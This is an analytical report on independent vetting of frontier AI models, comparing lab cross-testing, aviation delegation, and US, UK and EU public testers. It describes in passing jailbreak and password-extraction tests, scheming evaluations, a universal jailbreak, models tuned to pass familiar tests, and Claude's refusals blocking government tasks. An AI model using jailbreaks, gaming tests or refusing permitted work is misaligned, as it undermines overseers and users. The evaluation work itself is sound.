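In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models and published the results simultaneously in August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Its staff used Anthropic's public API, and both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The tests were designed to find what kinds of worrying behaviour the models might attempt in deliberately difficult situations, and didn't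 estimate how often it would occur in ordinary use.

OpenAI tested whether a model obeys its standing instructions when a user tries to override them. In one test, the instructions contained a secret password and the tester tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models matched o3's perfect score. They did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour.

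Anthropic's staff found no serious misalignment in any of the models they tested, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

Each company reported some results that favored its competitor. OpenAI found that Claude beat OpenAI's models at some tasks, and Anthropic found an OpenAI model more robust than its own. That is encouraging, but the stakes were low. The models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay their release, and each company knew that the other was about to publish findings about its products.

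The exercise also exposed a technical problem with using a rival's tests. OpenAI's staff had found some of their trick conversations by attacking particular OpenAI models, and then replayed them to Claude. A conversation that exploits one model's weakness may miss a different weakness in another. OpenAI acknowledged that this made Claude's good results on that test less surprising. In one jailbreak test, Claude performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI's staff accounted for errors by the automatic grader, which someone who wanted to make a rival look bad could have ignored.

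Both companies still learned from the exercise. Anthropic tested situations that OpenAI had not emphasised, such as ones in which a model might act as a whistleblower, and OpenAI re-examined some of its own tests as a result. OpenAI added that common testing tools would make such exercises easier, and that independent evaluators such as the American and British government institutes could help with this.

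The exercise covered a small part of what a vetting body would have to examine. Neither company inspected the other's internal practices, and because safeguards were relaxed, the tests did not measure the full protection customers would get. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, was not included because the company had not yet released it, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out, and it said in its report that the new model had improved on several of the weaknesses under discussion, but Anthropic had not checked this claim.

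Shortly after the research, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team from Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken terms that forbid using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the cutoff was unrelated to the research, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. Even if Zaremba is right, an evaluator who works for a competitor depends on access that the company under test has commercial reasons to withdraw.

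The two companies later came close to a further agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), a second-hand account for investors, says negotiations reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests some concerns the lawyers would have had. A tester learns where a rival's model is strong and where it fails, which companies normally protect as trade secrets. The tester could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, known as distillation.

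### Musk's proposal for review by competitors

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, wants rival developers to test each other's models before release. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, he proposed giving competitors a week or two with each new model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The government would act only if a competitor raised a safety problem and the developer wasn't addressing it. This would go well beyond the companies' existing cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members share information about threats and vulnerabilities but not unreleased models. xAI is not a member.

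At a conference in September, Musk extended the idea to China. He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies, according to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026). Each would run its own tests on the others' models for abilities such as helping someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, or deliberately deceiving people.

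Musk's best argument is that developers have blind spots about their own models. They can tune a model until it passes familiar tests without making it safer, but it is harder to do this when several teams use different tests. Musk compared this to proofreading, where writers stop seeing their own mistakes, according to 李 in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. The 2025 exercise gives this argument some support, since Anthropic's tests put OpenAI's models in unfamiliar situations.

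Musk's argument about incentives is weaker. He says competitors have "an incentive to keep the others honest", and a company does gain if it finds a real danger in a rival's product. But it also gains if a false alarm delays that product by a month. A handful of companies that test one another repeatedly may instead go easy on each other, because each knows its own model will be next.

Somebody would therefore have to decide which warnings to believe. Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model is fit for release, yet his plan would send them the hardest cases, in which two companies' engineers disagree about a danger. To settle those cases, the government would need its own experts or outside experts it trusted. Nuclear operators also review one another's plants, but a regulator with its own inspectors oversees the plants as well.

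Musk suggests deterring copying by auditing logs of what testers do and having companies publish their testing tools. The logs would reveal a crude attempt to extract a model's knowledge, but they would be less useful against a tester who ran plausible safety tests and later used the answers for something else.

Legal liability could make companies take a rival's warning seriously. Musk said a developer that released a model despite such a warning would face "enormous" liability. Ehsan points out that this also gives a company a reason not to join, because the first to accept outside testing creates a written record of known risks, while its competitors avoid creating one. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage.

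The Chinese part of the plan faces further difficulties. Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, reported that experts thought the US and Chinese presidents were unlikely to reach a sweeping AI deal at their meeting that month. Curi found scepticism that such fierce rivals would review each other's models. The US government, which had frozen Anthropic's strongest models in June, would be very unlikely to let a Chinese company probe the next ones without conditions.

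Musk's proposal needs no new law, and he thinks it could start at once. He cites the American film industry, which set up its own ratings system to head off government censorship. But a rival testing a model through an API sees only the answers to the questions it thought to ask, whereas film raters can watch the whole film. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more guarded about leaving safety to the leading developers, writing that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and should include academia and other countries. Nadella's objection also applies to the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

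### How aviation authorises manufacturers' employees

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk industries, mainly in the United States. It finds that public bodies are heavily involved in every step of aviation auditing, from designing the checks to collecting and judging the evidence. In practice, though, manufacturers' employees do much of this work on the government's behalf.

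The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that aircraft designs meet US safety rules. It has long allowed qualified private individuals to make some of the necessary findings. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the system it uses for large manufacturers such as Boeing, it authorises a whole company to run a unit of delegates. The process works as follows:

1. The company applies to the FAA, which assesses its experience and approves a manual for how the unit will operate.
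2. The company selects employees for the unit and pays their salaries. In an older system, the FAA appointed each delegate individually, and delegates dealt more directly with its engineers.
3. For a new aircraft, the company submits a plan that lists the rules the design must meet and how the company will show that it meets them. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate.
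4. Delegates review drawings and analyses, approve test plans, watch tests and sign findings that parts of the design comply. A company's authorisation may also let them sign the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs.
5. The FAA issues the type certificate, which approves the design as a whole. It also decides on exemptions and on special conditions for features that existing rules don't cover. It can inspect the unit, take back particular tasks or withdraw the company's authorisation.

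A delegate is supposed to apply the rules as an FAA engineer would. But the delegate's salary, promotion and job security depend on a company that wants its aircraft approved on time.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added the software because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled.

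Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a modest extension of an existing system that would operate only in unusual conditions. During development, the company gave the software more power to move the tail and let it act at lower speeds, which made a malfunction more dangerous. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but that key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training did not. The FAA's engineers didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of the software until after the first crash.

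The FAA had delegated much of the relevant work to Boeing. Its office overseeing the company had a few dozen staff, while Boeing had well over a thousand delegates. The office could therefore check only a sample of their findings, and it relied on Boeing to point out what was new or risky. Because its understanding of the system was outdated, it could not sensibly decide which tasks to keep for itself.

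The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that some Boeing delegates knew of safety concerns that did not reach the FAA. For example, delegates knew but did not tell the FAA that a company test pilot in a simulator had taken much longer to react to an unwanted MCAS activation than Boeing's safety analysis assumed. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee also published, a substantial minority of the delegates who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and many feared consequences if they reported it.

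The survey measured delegates' perceptions, so it can't show that pressure led any of them to sign a false finding. It does show that delegates recognized the conflict of interest two years before the first crash. The committee also faulted the FAA, whose managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, decisions that more government staff would not have prevented.

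### The reforms, and Boeing's authority since

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act kept delegation but required companies to get the FAA's approval before adding delegates to their units. It also required the FAA to assign advisers to delegates and banned companies from interfering with the delegates' work. Manufacturers had to disclose safety-critical information, including later changes to systems such as MCAS. The Act limited the delegation of critical new design features until the FAA had examined them and the assumptions behind them, including how quickly pilots would react.

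The Act also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing, and the panel reported in February 2024. Boeing had by then reorganised the management of its delegates, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but not removed them. Managers could still punish a delegate through pay or through the rankings used to decide layoffs. The panel also found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced, and it heard doubts about whether the company's channels for reporting concerns were confidential.

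The FAA has adjusted Boeing's authority in stages. After the crashes, it stopped Boeing's delegates from signing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 after production defects. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years. That September it let the delegates resume signing certificates for some aircraft of both types, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. The agency argued that this would free inspectors to spend more time watching production. Alternating weeks also lets the FAA compare the two groups, and an unusual difference between them would be a warning.

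### Why aviation kept its delegates

American airlines had one of their safest periods while manufacturers' employees were doing much of the certification work. Between early 2009 and January 2025, no US airline had a crash that killed large numbers of people. Delegation doesn't fully explain this record, since pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also improved. But the record suggests that these employees don't routinely approve whatever their employers want.

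In 2020, a committee that the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes judged that delegation was sound. It also found that certifying the MAX as a new type of aircraft, rather than as a change to the 737, would not necessarily have made it safer. The acting head of the FAA had told Congress in 2019 that replacing delegates would take thousands of new employees and cost more than a billion dollars a year. The FAA would have had to recruit many of them from the manufacturers. The manufacturers would no longer have paid these recruits, but their past jobs there would still have created a conflict of interest.

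The agency that estimated the cost was defending its own system, and it assumed an all-or-nothing choice. Congress instead kept most delegates and moved the riskiest decisions back to the government.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Aviation delegates mostly check a design against written requirements that engineers have refined over decades. If a rule specifies the load a wing must bear, a second engineer can repeat the calculation and catch a dishonest answer. AI has few such requirements, so an employee who decides that a model's safeguards are "adequate" is making a judgement, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was biased. Delegation failed with MCAS, which was more like AI than most of the aircraft was, because it was new software whose danger depended on assumptions about human behaviour.

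Aviation regulators can also check past findings against a long record of accidents. Investigators recover flight recorders, establish causes and publish them, and the FAA can then change a rule or question the delegates who signed the findings. The public record of AI incidents is thinner. Curi reports that OpenAI disclosed six new incidents in September 2026 and proposed a framework for reporting them, but the framework is voluntary.

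Certifying a new airliner takes years, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released new models within about a month in the summer of 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Anyone overseeing developers' employees who vet AI models would have less time to notice a wrong finding, and the next model might already be in use by then.

Stein and colleagues offer a way to decide which work needs the most independence. In the industries they studied, public bodies did more of the auditing where risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify. Frontier AI has all these features. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings, and leave more of the other auditing to private firms under public oversight. Their study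 describes who does the auditing in each industry but didn't measure which arrangement works best, so it supports this division only indirectly.

A developer's employees are hardest to replace on the most sensitive tests. They could still do much of the work without deciding the result. They could explain how a system works, set up the model and run experiments chosen by an outside evaluator, who would watch and keep the records. The evaluator would also need to keep some tests hidden from them.

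If a vetting body lets developers' employees make findings as its delegates, aviation's reforms suggest some minimum protections. The body should approve each delegate and be able to remove one. Delegates should be able to contact it without going through a manager, and the company should not be able to use pay or layoffs to punish them for an unwelcome finding. The 2024 panel's report suggests that protecting pay will be hardest, since Boeing had not managed it five years after the second crash. The problem could be larger at an AI company, because employees often hold shares whose value may depend on the release they are judging.

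The rule on late changes would transfer most directly. A developer would have to tell the vetting body whenever it altered a model, its permissions or its monitoring after a test, and the body would decide whether to test again. Long after a delegate had signed off on the system, an employee could take just minutes to change something like the monitoring setting that METR found at Anthropic.

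## Can government officials do the vetting?

Aviation delegates are paid by the company whose aircraft they examine. Moving AI vetting into government removes the most obvious conflict of interest, because developers don't pay civil servants' salaries. But it also puts the evaluators under politicians, who may have their own reasons for wanting a model approved or a company punished. The United States faced this problem twice in 2026, at its AI testing centre and in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

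### What officials bring

If a developer refuses to cooperate with a private evaluator, the evaluator can do little except complain. But a legislature can give officials the power to demand records, inspect premises and keep a product off the market. Officials can sometimes act even without a law written for AI. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used existing export controls to freeze Anthropic's new models because it was worried about their offensive cyber capabilities, according to The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026).

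But public testers don't automatically have such powers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that the US testing centre, CAISSI, works through voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Its staff therefore have some of the same reasons as a private evaluator to stay on good terms with the companies.

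Officials with security clearance can read intelligence about what hostile states and terrorist groups are attempting and test models using weapons secrets that most private evaluators are not allowed to see. But the United States generally grants clearances only to its own citizens, which rules out many AI researchers.

Officials also have less to gain personally from the result. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. A recruit from a developer would usually have to sell any shares in the company or stay out of its cases. Such recruits are hard to attract. Hatheway writes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, for pay that universities can't match, and governments have the same difficulty.

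### CAISSI's year without a permanent director

CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run it, but he was out of the job within days.

Accounts differ on the reason. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when the department picked somebody else, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

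The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took charge of the centre as well, and it still had no permanent director in November.

If the Post's account is right, the White House treated Burns's past job at Anthropic as grounds for removal, when Burns could have stayed out of decisions about the company instead. Anthropic had been in a public fight with the Pentagon since February. Other researchers who have worked at a frontier developer would now have to consider whether their former employer might also fall out of favour.

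The centre's public reports stopped while Fall was still in charge. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models. An anonymous tracker, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials who gave the order. It links the halt to a June 2 executive order that moved testing towards a classified process under the national security agencies. The tracker is weak evidence for those details, but the halt itself is well supported. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirmed in November that the centre had stopped publishing, and said that members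 of Congress had begun in August to ask why.

The rules for testing are secret as well. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

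Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped plan an attack could help an attacker. The government has less obvious reason to hide who does the testing, how long testers have and what happens when a model does badly.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report from The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. About six months earlier, around the time Burns left, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement had begun informally.

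Critics of the move worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. The Associated Press gave no example of this, but outsiders would have trouble noticing it while the findings stay unpublished.

### The case for closeness to the White House

Other people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. The agency puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Representative Trahan's office put it at $15 million in June. If each employee cost $200,000 in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computing power.

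Political influence also matters, because a small unit several layers down in the Commerce Department could find a serious danger and fail to get anyone's attention. An official who works for the president's advisers might be able to get a warning the same day to someone with the power to freeze a model. The administration has asked developers to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact but hasn't explained how it will monitor them. A stronger centre could do that monitoring.

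But the White House advisers would hold most of the influence, and they could also decide not to pass a finding on. Congress sets the centre's budget, so it could provide more money without moving the staff. The Great American AI Act draft would have given the centre $100 million a year and left it in the Commerce Department. If the government wants warnings to reach the president quickly, it could require the centre to send urgent ones to the White House and Congress at the same time, and leave the centre's director in control of its staff and publications.

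### How *Trump v. Slaughter* limits protection for a new regulator

A director who controls publications needs some protection against dismissal for publishing bad news. Congress used to provide this by creating commissions whose members served fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

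The U.S. Supreme Court overturned it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. President Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that officials who exercise it act on the president's behalf. The president must therefore be able to supervise them, including by removing them at will. Roberts found that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court. Congress therefore could not protect the FTC's members from such removal.

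An AI regulator that could write binding rules or order a developer to withdraw a model would have similar powers. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to apply to other commissions that bring cases in federal court, issue binding regulations and adjudicate claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does all three. A FINRA for AI would therefore gain less than it once might have from answering to a commission like the SEC, because the president could probably dismiss the commissioners as easily as a Treasury official.

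Gadinis describes the result as leaving every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under the White House, but the opinion is a little narrower. Roberts left open the status of the Federal Reserve and of judges on specialised courts such as the Tax Court. He also wrote that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", a phrase from a 1976 case. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the main opinion except the section containing these reservations.

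According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a five-to-four majority of the Court in a separate case, *Trump v. Cook*, placed the Federal Reserve among the bodies that do not exercise executive power, and refused to let the president remove one of its governors while the litigation continued. In *Slaughter*, Roberts tied the possible exception for the Federal Reserve to the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that presidents did not fully control. AI vetting has no such history, so the exception offers little to AI regulators.

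The reservation about investigating and informing is more promising. Congress might be able to protect the head of a body from dismissal if the body only tested models and published the results, while a removable official decided whether to block a release. This would fit Kalkar and colleagues' recommendation to separate testing from deciding. No court has approved this arrangement for AI, though, and the court in the 1976 case treated such powers as a way of helping Congress legislate. The safest place for the testers might therefore be the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president.

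Roberts replied to proposals of this kind by arguing that insulating an agency from the president doesn't insulate it from politics, and often makes it more subservient to Congress. He also thought voters who dislike a decision should know whom to blame. That is a good reason to have an elected leader answer for a ban on a widely used model, but a weaker reason to let the same leader control how the model's abilities are measured, because voters can't judge the ban without a measurement they trust.

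### The Pentagon as Anthropic's customer and judge

Governments also buy AI. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, declared one of its suppliers a security risk. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how this happened.

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for Top Secret work after an 18-month examination, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

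That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. The two threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

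Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In the first, the California court ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The court also found the designation arbitrary. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press.

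A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the other law on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

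The courts gave different weight to Claude's refusals. The California court found an innocent explanation for one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem once it learned of it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

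Even the California court accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. But a military buyer can regard a safeguard as a defect, which is a problem for vetting. The Pentagon might exclude a model because it reliably refuses certain tasks, even though a public evaluator might give the developer credit for those refusals. If one administration controls both the purchase and the safety test, a developer has a reason to remove safeguards the military dislikes before submitting the model.

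A government that depends on a model may also want it to get a favourable result. According to the California court, the US government was discussing using Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive settings while it defended its case against the company. Its officials therefore had reasons to be both harsh and lenient towards Anthropic. Testers in a separate department would be somewhat removed from these interests, but in the United States their superiors would still answer to the same president.

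### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has done more than the United States to attract specialists to a public testing body. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the science and technology ministry. It has had a budget of about £66 million a year, roughly in line with the Associated Press's comparison with CAISI. It has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, well above normal civil service pay but far below what the leading developers offer.

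The institute has recruited people from those developers. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Their experience probably helps the institute keep up with the companies, but they also have the kind of past tie to developers that reportedly led to Burns losing his job in Washington.

The institute's published work shows the clearest contrast with CAISSI. Gadinis recounts that OpenAI gave the institute GPT-5.5 before launch. The institute found a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of forbidden request, and published the result. OpenAI had an interest in a cleaner report, and the British government, which was keen to attract AI companies, may have had one too, but neither prevented publication.

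The institute is independent only by custom, though. The government created it without an act of Parliament, so it has no legal power of its own to demand a model or stop a release. It depends on developers for early access. Ministers can also change its job by announcement. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

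On the day of that change, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services, and it signed a similar one with OpenAI that July. So the ministry that houses the testers is also trying to bring the companies' technology and investment into Britain. A law guaranteeing the institute's access and its right to publish would protect it better than goodwill does, and a multi-year budget would also help.

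### The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the three. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. If a developer's documents don't show whether it has followed the rules, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses.

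After an evaluation, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its powers to enforce the rules for these models took effect in August 2026, so it has had little time to use them.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a model on its behalf, so it doesn't have to employ every evaluator permanently. These experts can include members of a scientific panel that the Act created. The panel has up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. It can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, which gives outsiders a way to start an investigation that officials might prefer to avoid.

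The Act sets these rules on conflicts of interest for the panel:

- Members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.
- They must act impartially and may not seek or take instructions from anyone.
- Each member must publish a declaration of interests.
- The AI Office must have a system for preventing and managing conflicts.

Experts whom the Commission appoints from outside the panel for an evaluation must meet the same standard of expertise and independence.

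The first rule clearly excludes a developer's current employees. It is less clear whether it excludes a researcher who left a developer last year, because the Act's article on the panel sets no cooling-off period. Many members will also come from universities, and Hatheway notes that researchers there rely on corporate partnerships for computing power. The rule may not cover that tie. Publishing declarations at least lets outsiders object to an appointment.

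The AI Office also has a political interest. The Commission promotes European AI and funds computing centres for it, while most of the frontier developers the office oversees are American. Washington could accuse the office of protecting European companies if it restricted an American model, and critics could accuse it of giving in if it cleared one during a trade dispute. In either case, the panel members' findings would be more credible if the Commission published them before announcing its decision.

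### When Stein and colleagues would choose public evaluators

All the governments in these cases have conflicts of interest, but private evaluators have their own. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems to work out when the advantages of public bodies outweigh their disadvantages. Eight are American and cover aircraft safety, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial products, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power networks. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms.

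They describe four kinds of evaluator in idealised form:

| Evaluator | Main influence on independence | Resources | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Public scrutiny | Slow to adjust | Government builds it if the subject attracts attention | Legal mandates and clearances |
| Firm that a public body appoints | Good work wins the next appointment | Slow tendering | Specialists | Depends on clearance |
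| Firm that the company chooses | Leniency may win the next contract | Flexible | Specialists | Depends on clearance |
| Company's own staff | The company's private interests | Directly available | Detailed knowledge of the product | Internal access |

Their method has three steps. They first ask how critical an audit is, looking for features such as uncertain risks and sensitive information, which tended to bring in public bodies in the industries they studied. A critical audit calls for a public body or an evaluator appointed by one. They then ask who has the staff, skill and access to do the audit, or could efficiently acquire them. Finally, they match the evaluator to the work.

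Government officials' role in vetting varies widely by industry. Public bodies judge the evidence on cybersecurity at nuclear plants themselves, because a failure could be catastrophic and the evidence is sensitive. Radio devices are numerous and relatively harmless, so private firms collect and judge the evidence while a public body checks the firms.

Stein and colleagues consider the most dangerous AI tests to be more like those in the nuclear industry. A public body could handle these tests because there are few frontier developers. They suggest it might work with outside experts and senior staff from the developer, and be funded by both public budgets and industry fees. They roughly estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of employees. CAISI's $10 million would fall far short of paying for that many staff.

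The method assumes that public scrutiny makes a public body independent. CAISSI's experience suggests that a government can remove that scrutiny with one instruction. If a public evaluator's findings and testing rules are secret, it loses much of the advantage that Stein and colleagues say it has over a private one, though it keeps its clearances and any legal powers. Their recommendation is more convincing for a body that is legally required to publish.

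### How to handle classified findings

Publishing everything would be dangerous because testing a frontier model may produce information useful for an attack. Nguyen and colleagues note that FINRA has never had this problem in overseeing brokers. They also expect a body with early access to every developer's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

The government could give the work to its intelligence agencies. In May 2026 the White House was considering having the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence help oversee model reviews, according to a New York Times report that Hatheway cites. Hatheway objects that such a review would focus on national security and neglect issues like privacy and the reliability of information. Nguyen and colleagues fear that the vetting body could become a subsidiary of the intelligence agencies without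 the protections that normally apply to those agencies. They also warn against excluding the agencies, because models' dangerous abilities might then go unexamined until an adversary found them.

As a compromise, they propose a small team with security clearance inside the intelligence agencies. The team would use what it knows about real threats to help evaluators design better tests, but the government would not write the tests. For example, the team might advise evaluators to examine a particular method of attack without saying which foreign group was using it.

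Nguyen and colleagues would divide the results into three levels. The public would see an unclassified rating of each model, the developer would receive confidential findings for fixing weaknesses, and only people with clearance would see the details of dangerous capabilities. They want these levels in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits. The halt to CAISSI's reports fits that warning, since the public lost even the general results.

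The proposal leaves open who would decide which level a finding belongs to. If the White House made that decision alone, it could hide an embarrassing rating by declaring it a matter of national security. A law could require the public rating in every case and let a reviewer outside the administration, such as a judge with access to classified material, settle disputes about the rest.

Private evaluators who join the cleared group would still depend on the government for their clearances. An administration might not need to dismiss a troublesome evaluator, because it could end that person's access to the evidence by withdrawing their clearance.

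## How independent are the outside groups that test models now?

Outside government, a few private groups do most of the independent testing of frontier models. They work by agreement with the developers, who usually keep some control over what the groups publish. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some of these groups work inside their offices. The evaluators now see much better evidence, but they depend more on the goodwill of the companies they examine.

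### Who pays the evaluators, and where their staff come from

The best-known group is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Most of its money comes from donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the EU AI Office. METR has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It is well funded for its size. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026.

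METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose in the relevant report any that remain.

Developers give METR many free tokens, the units of text they charge for when people use a model. METR could pay for some of these itself, but only the company that made an unreleased model can sell access to it. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees doesn't cover investors. It receives money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

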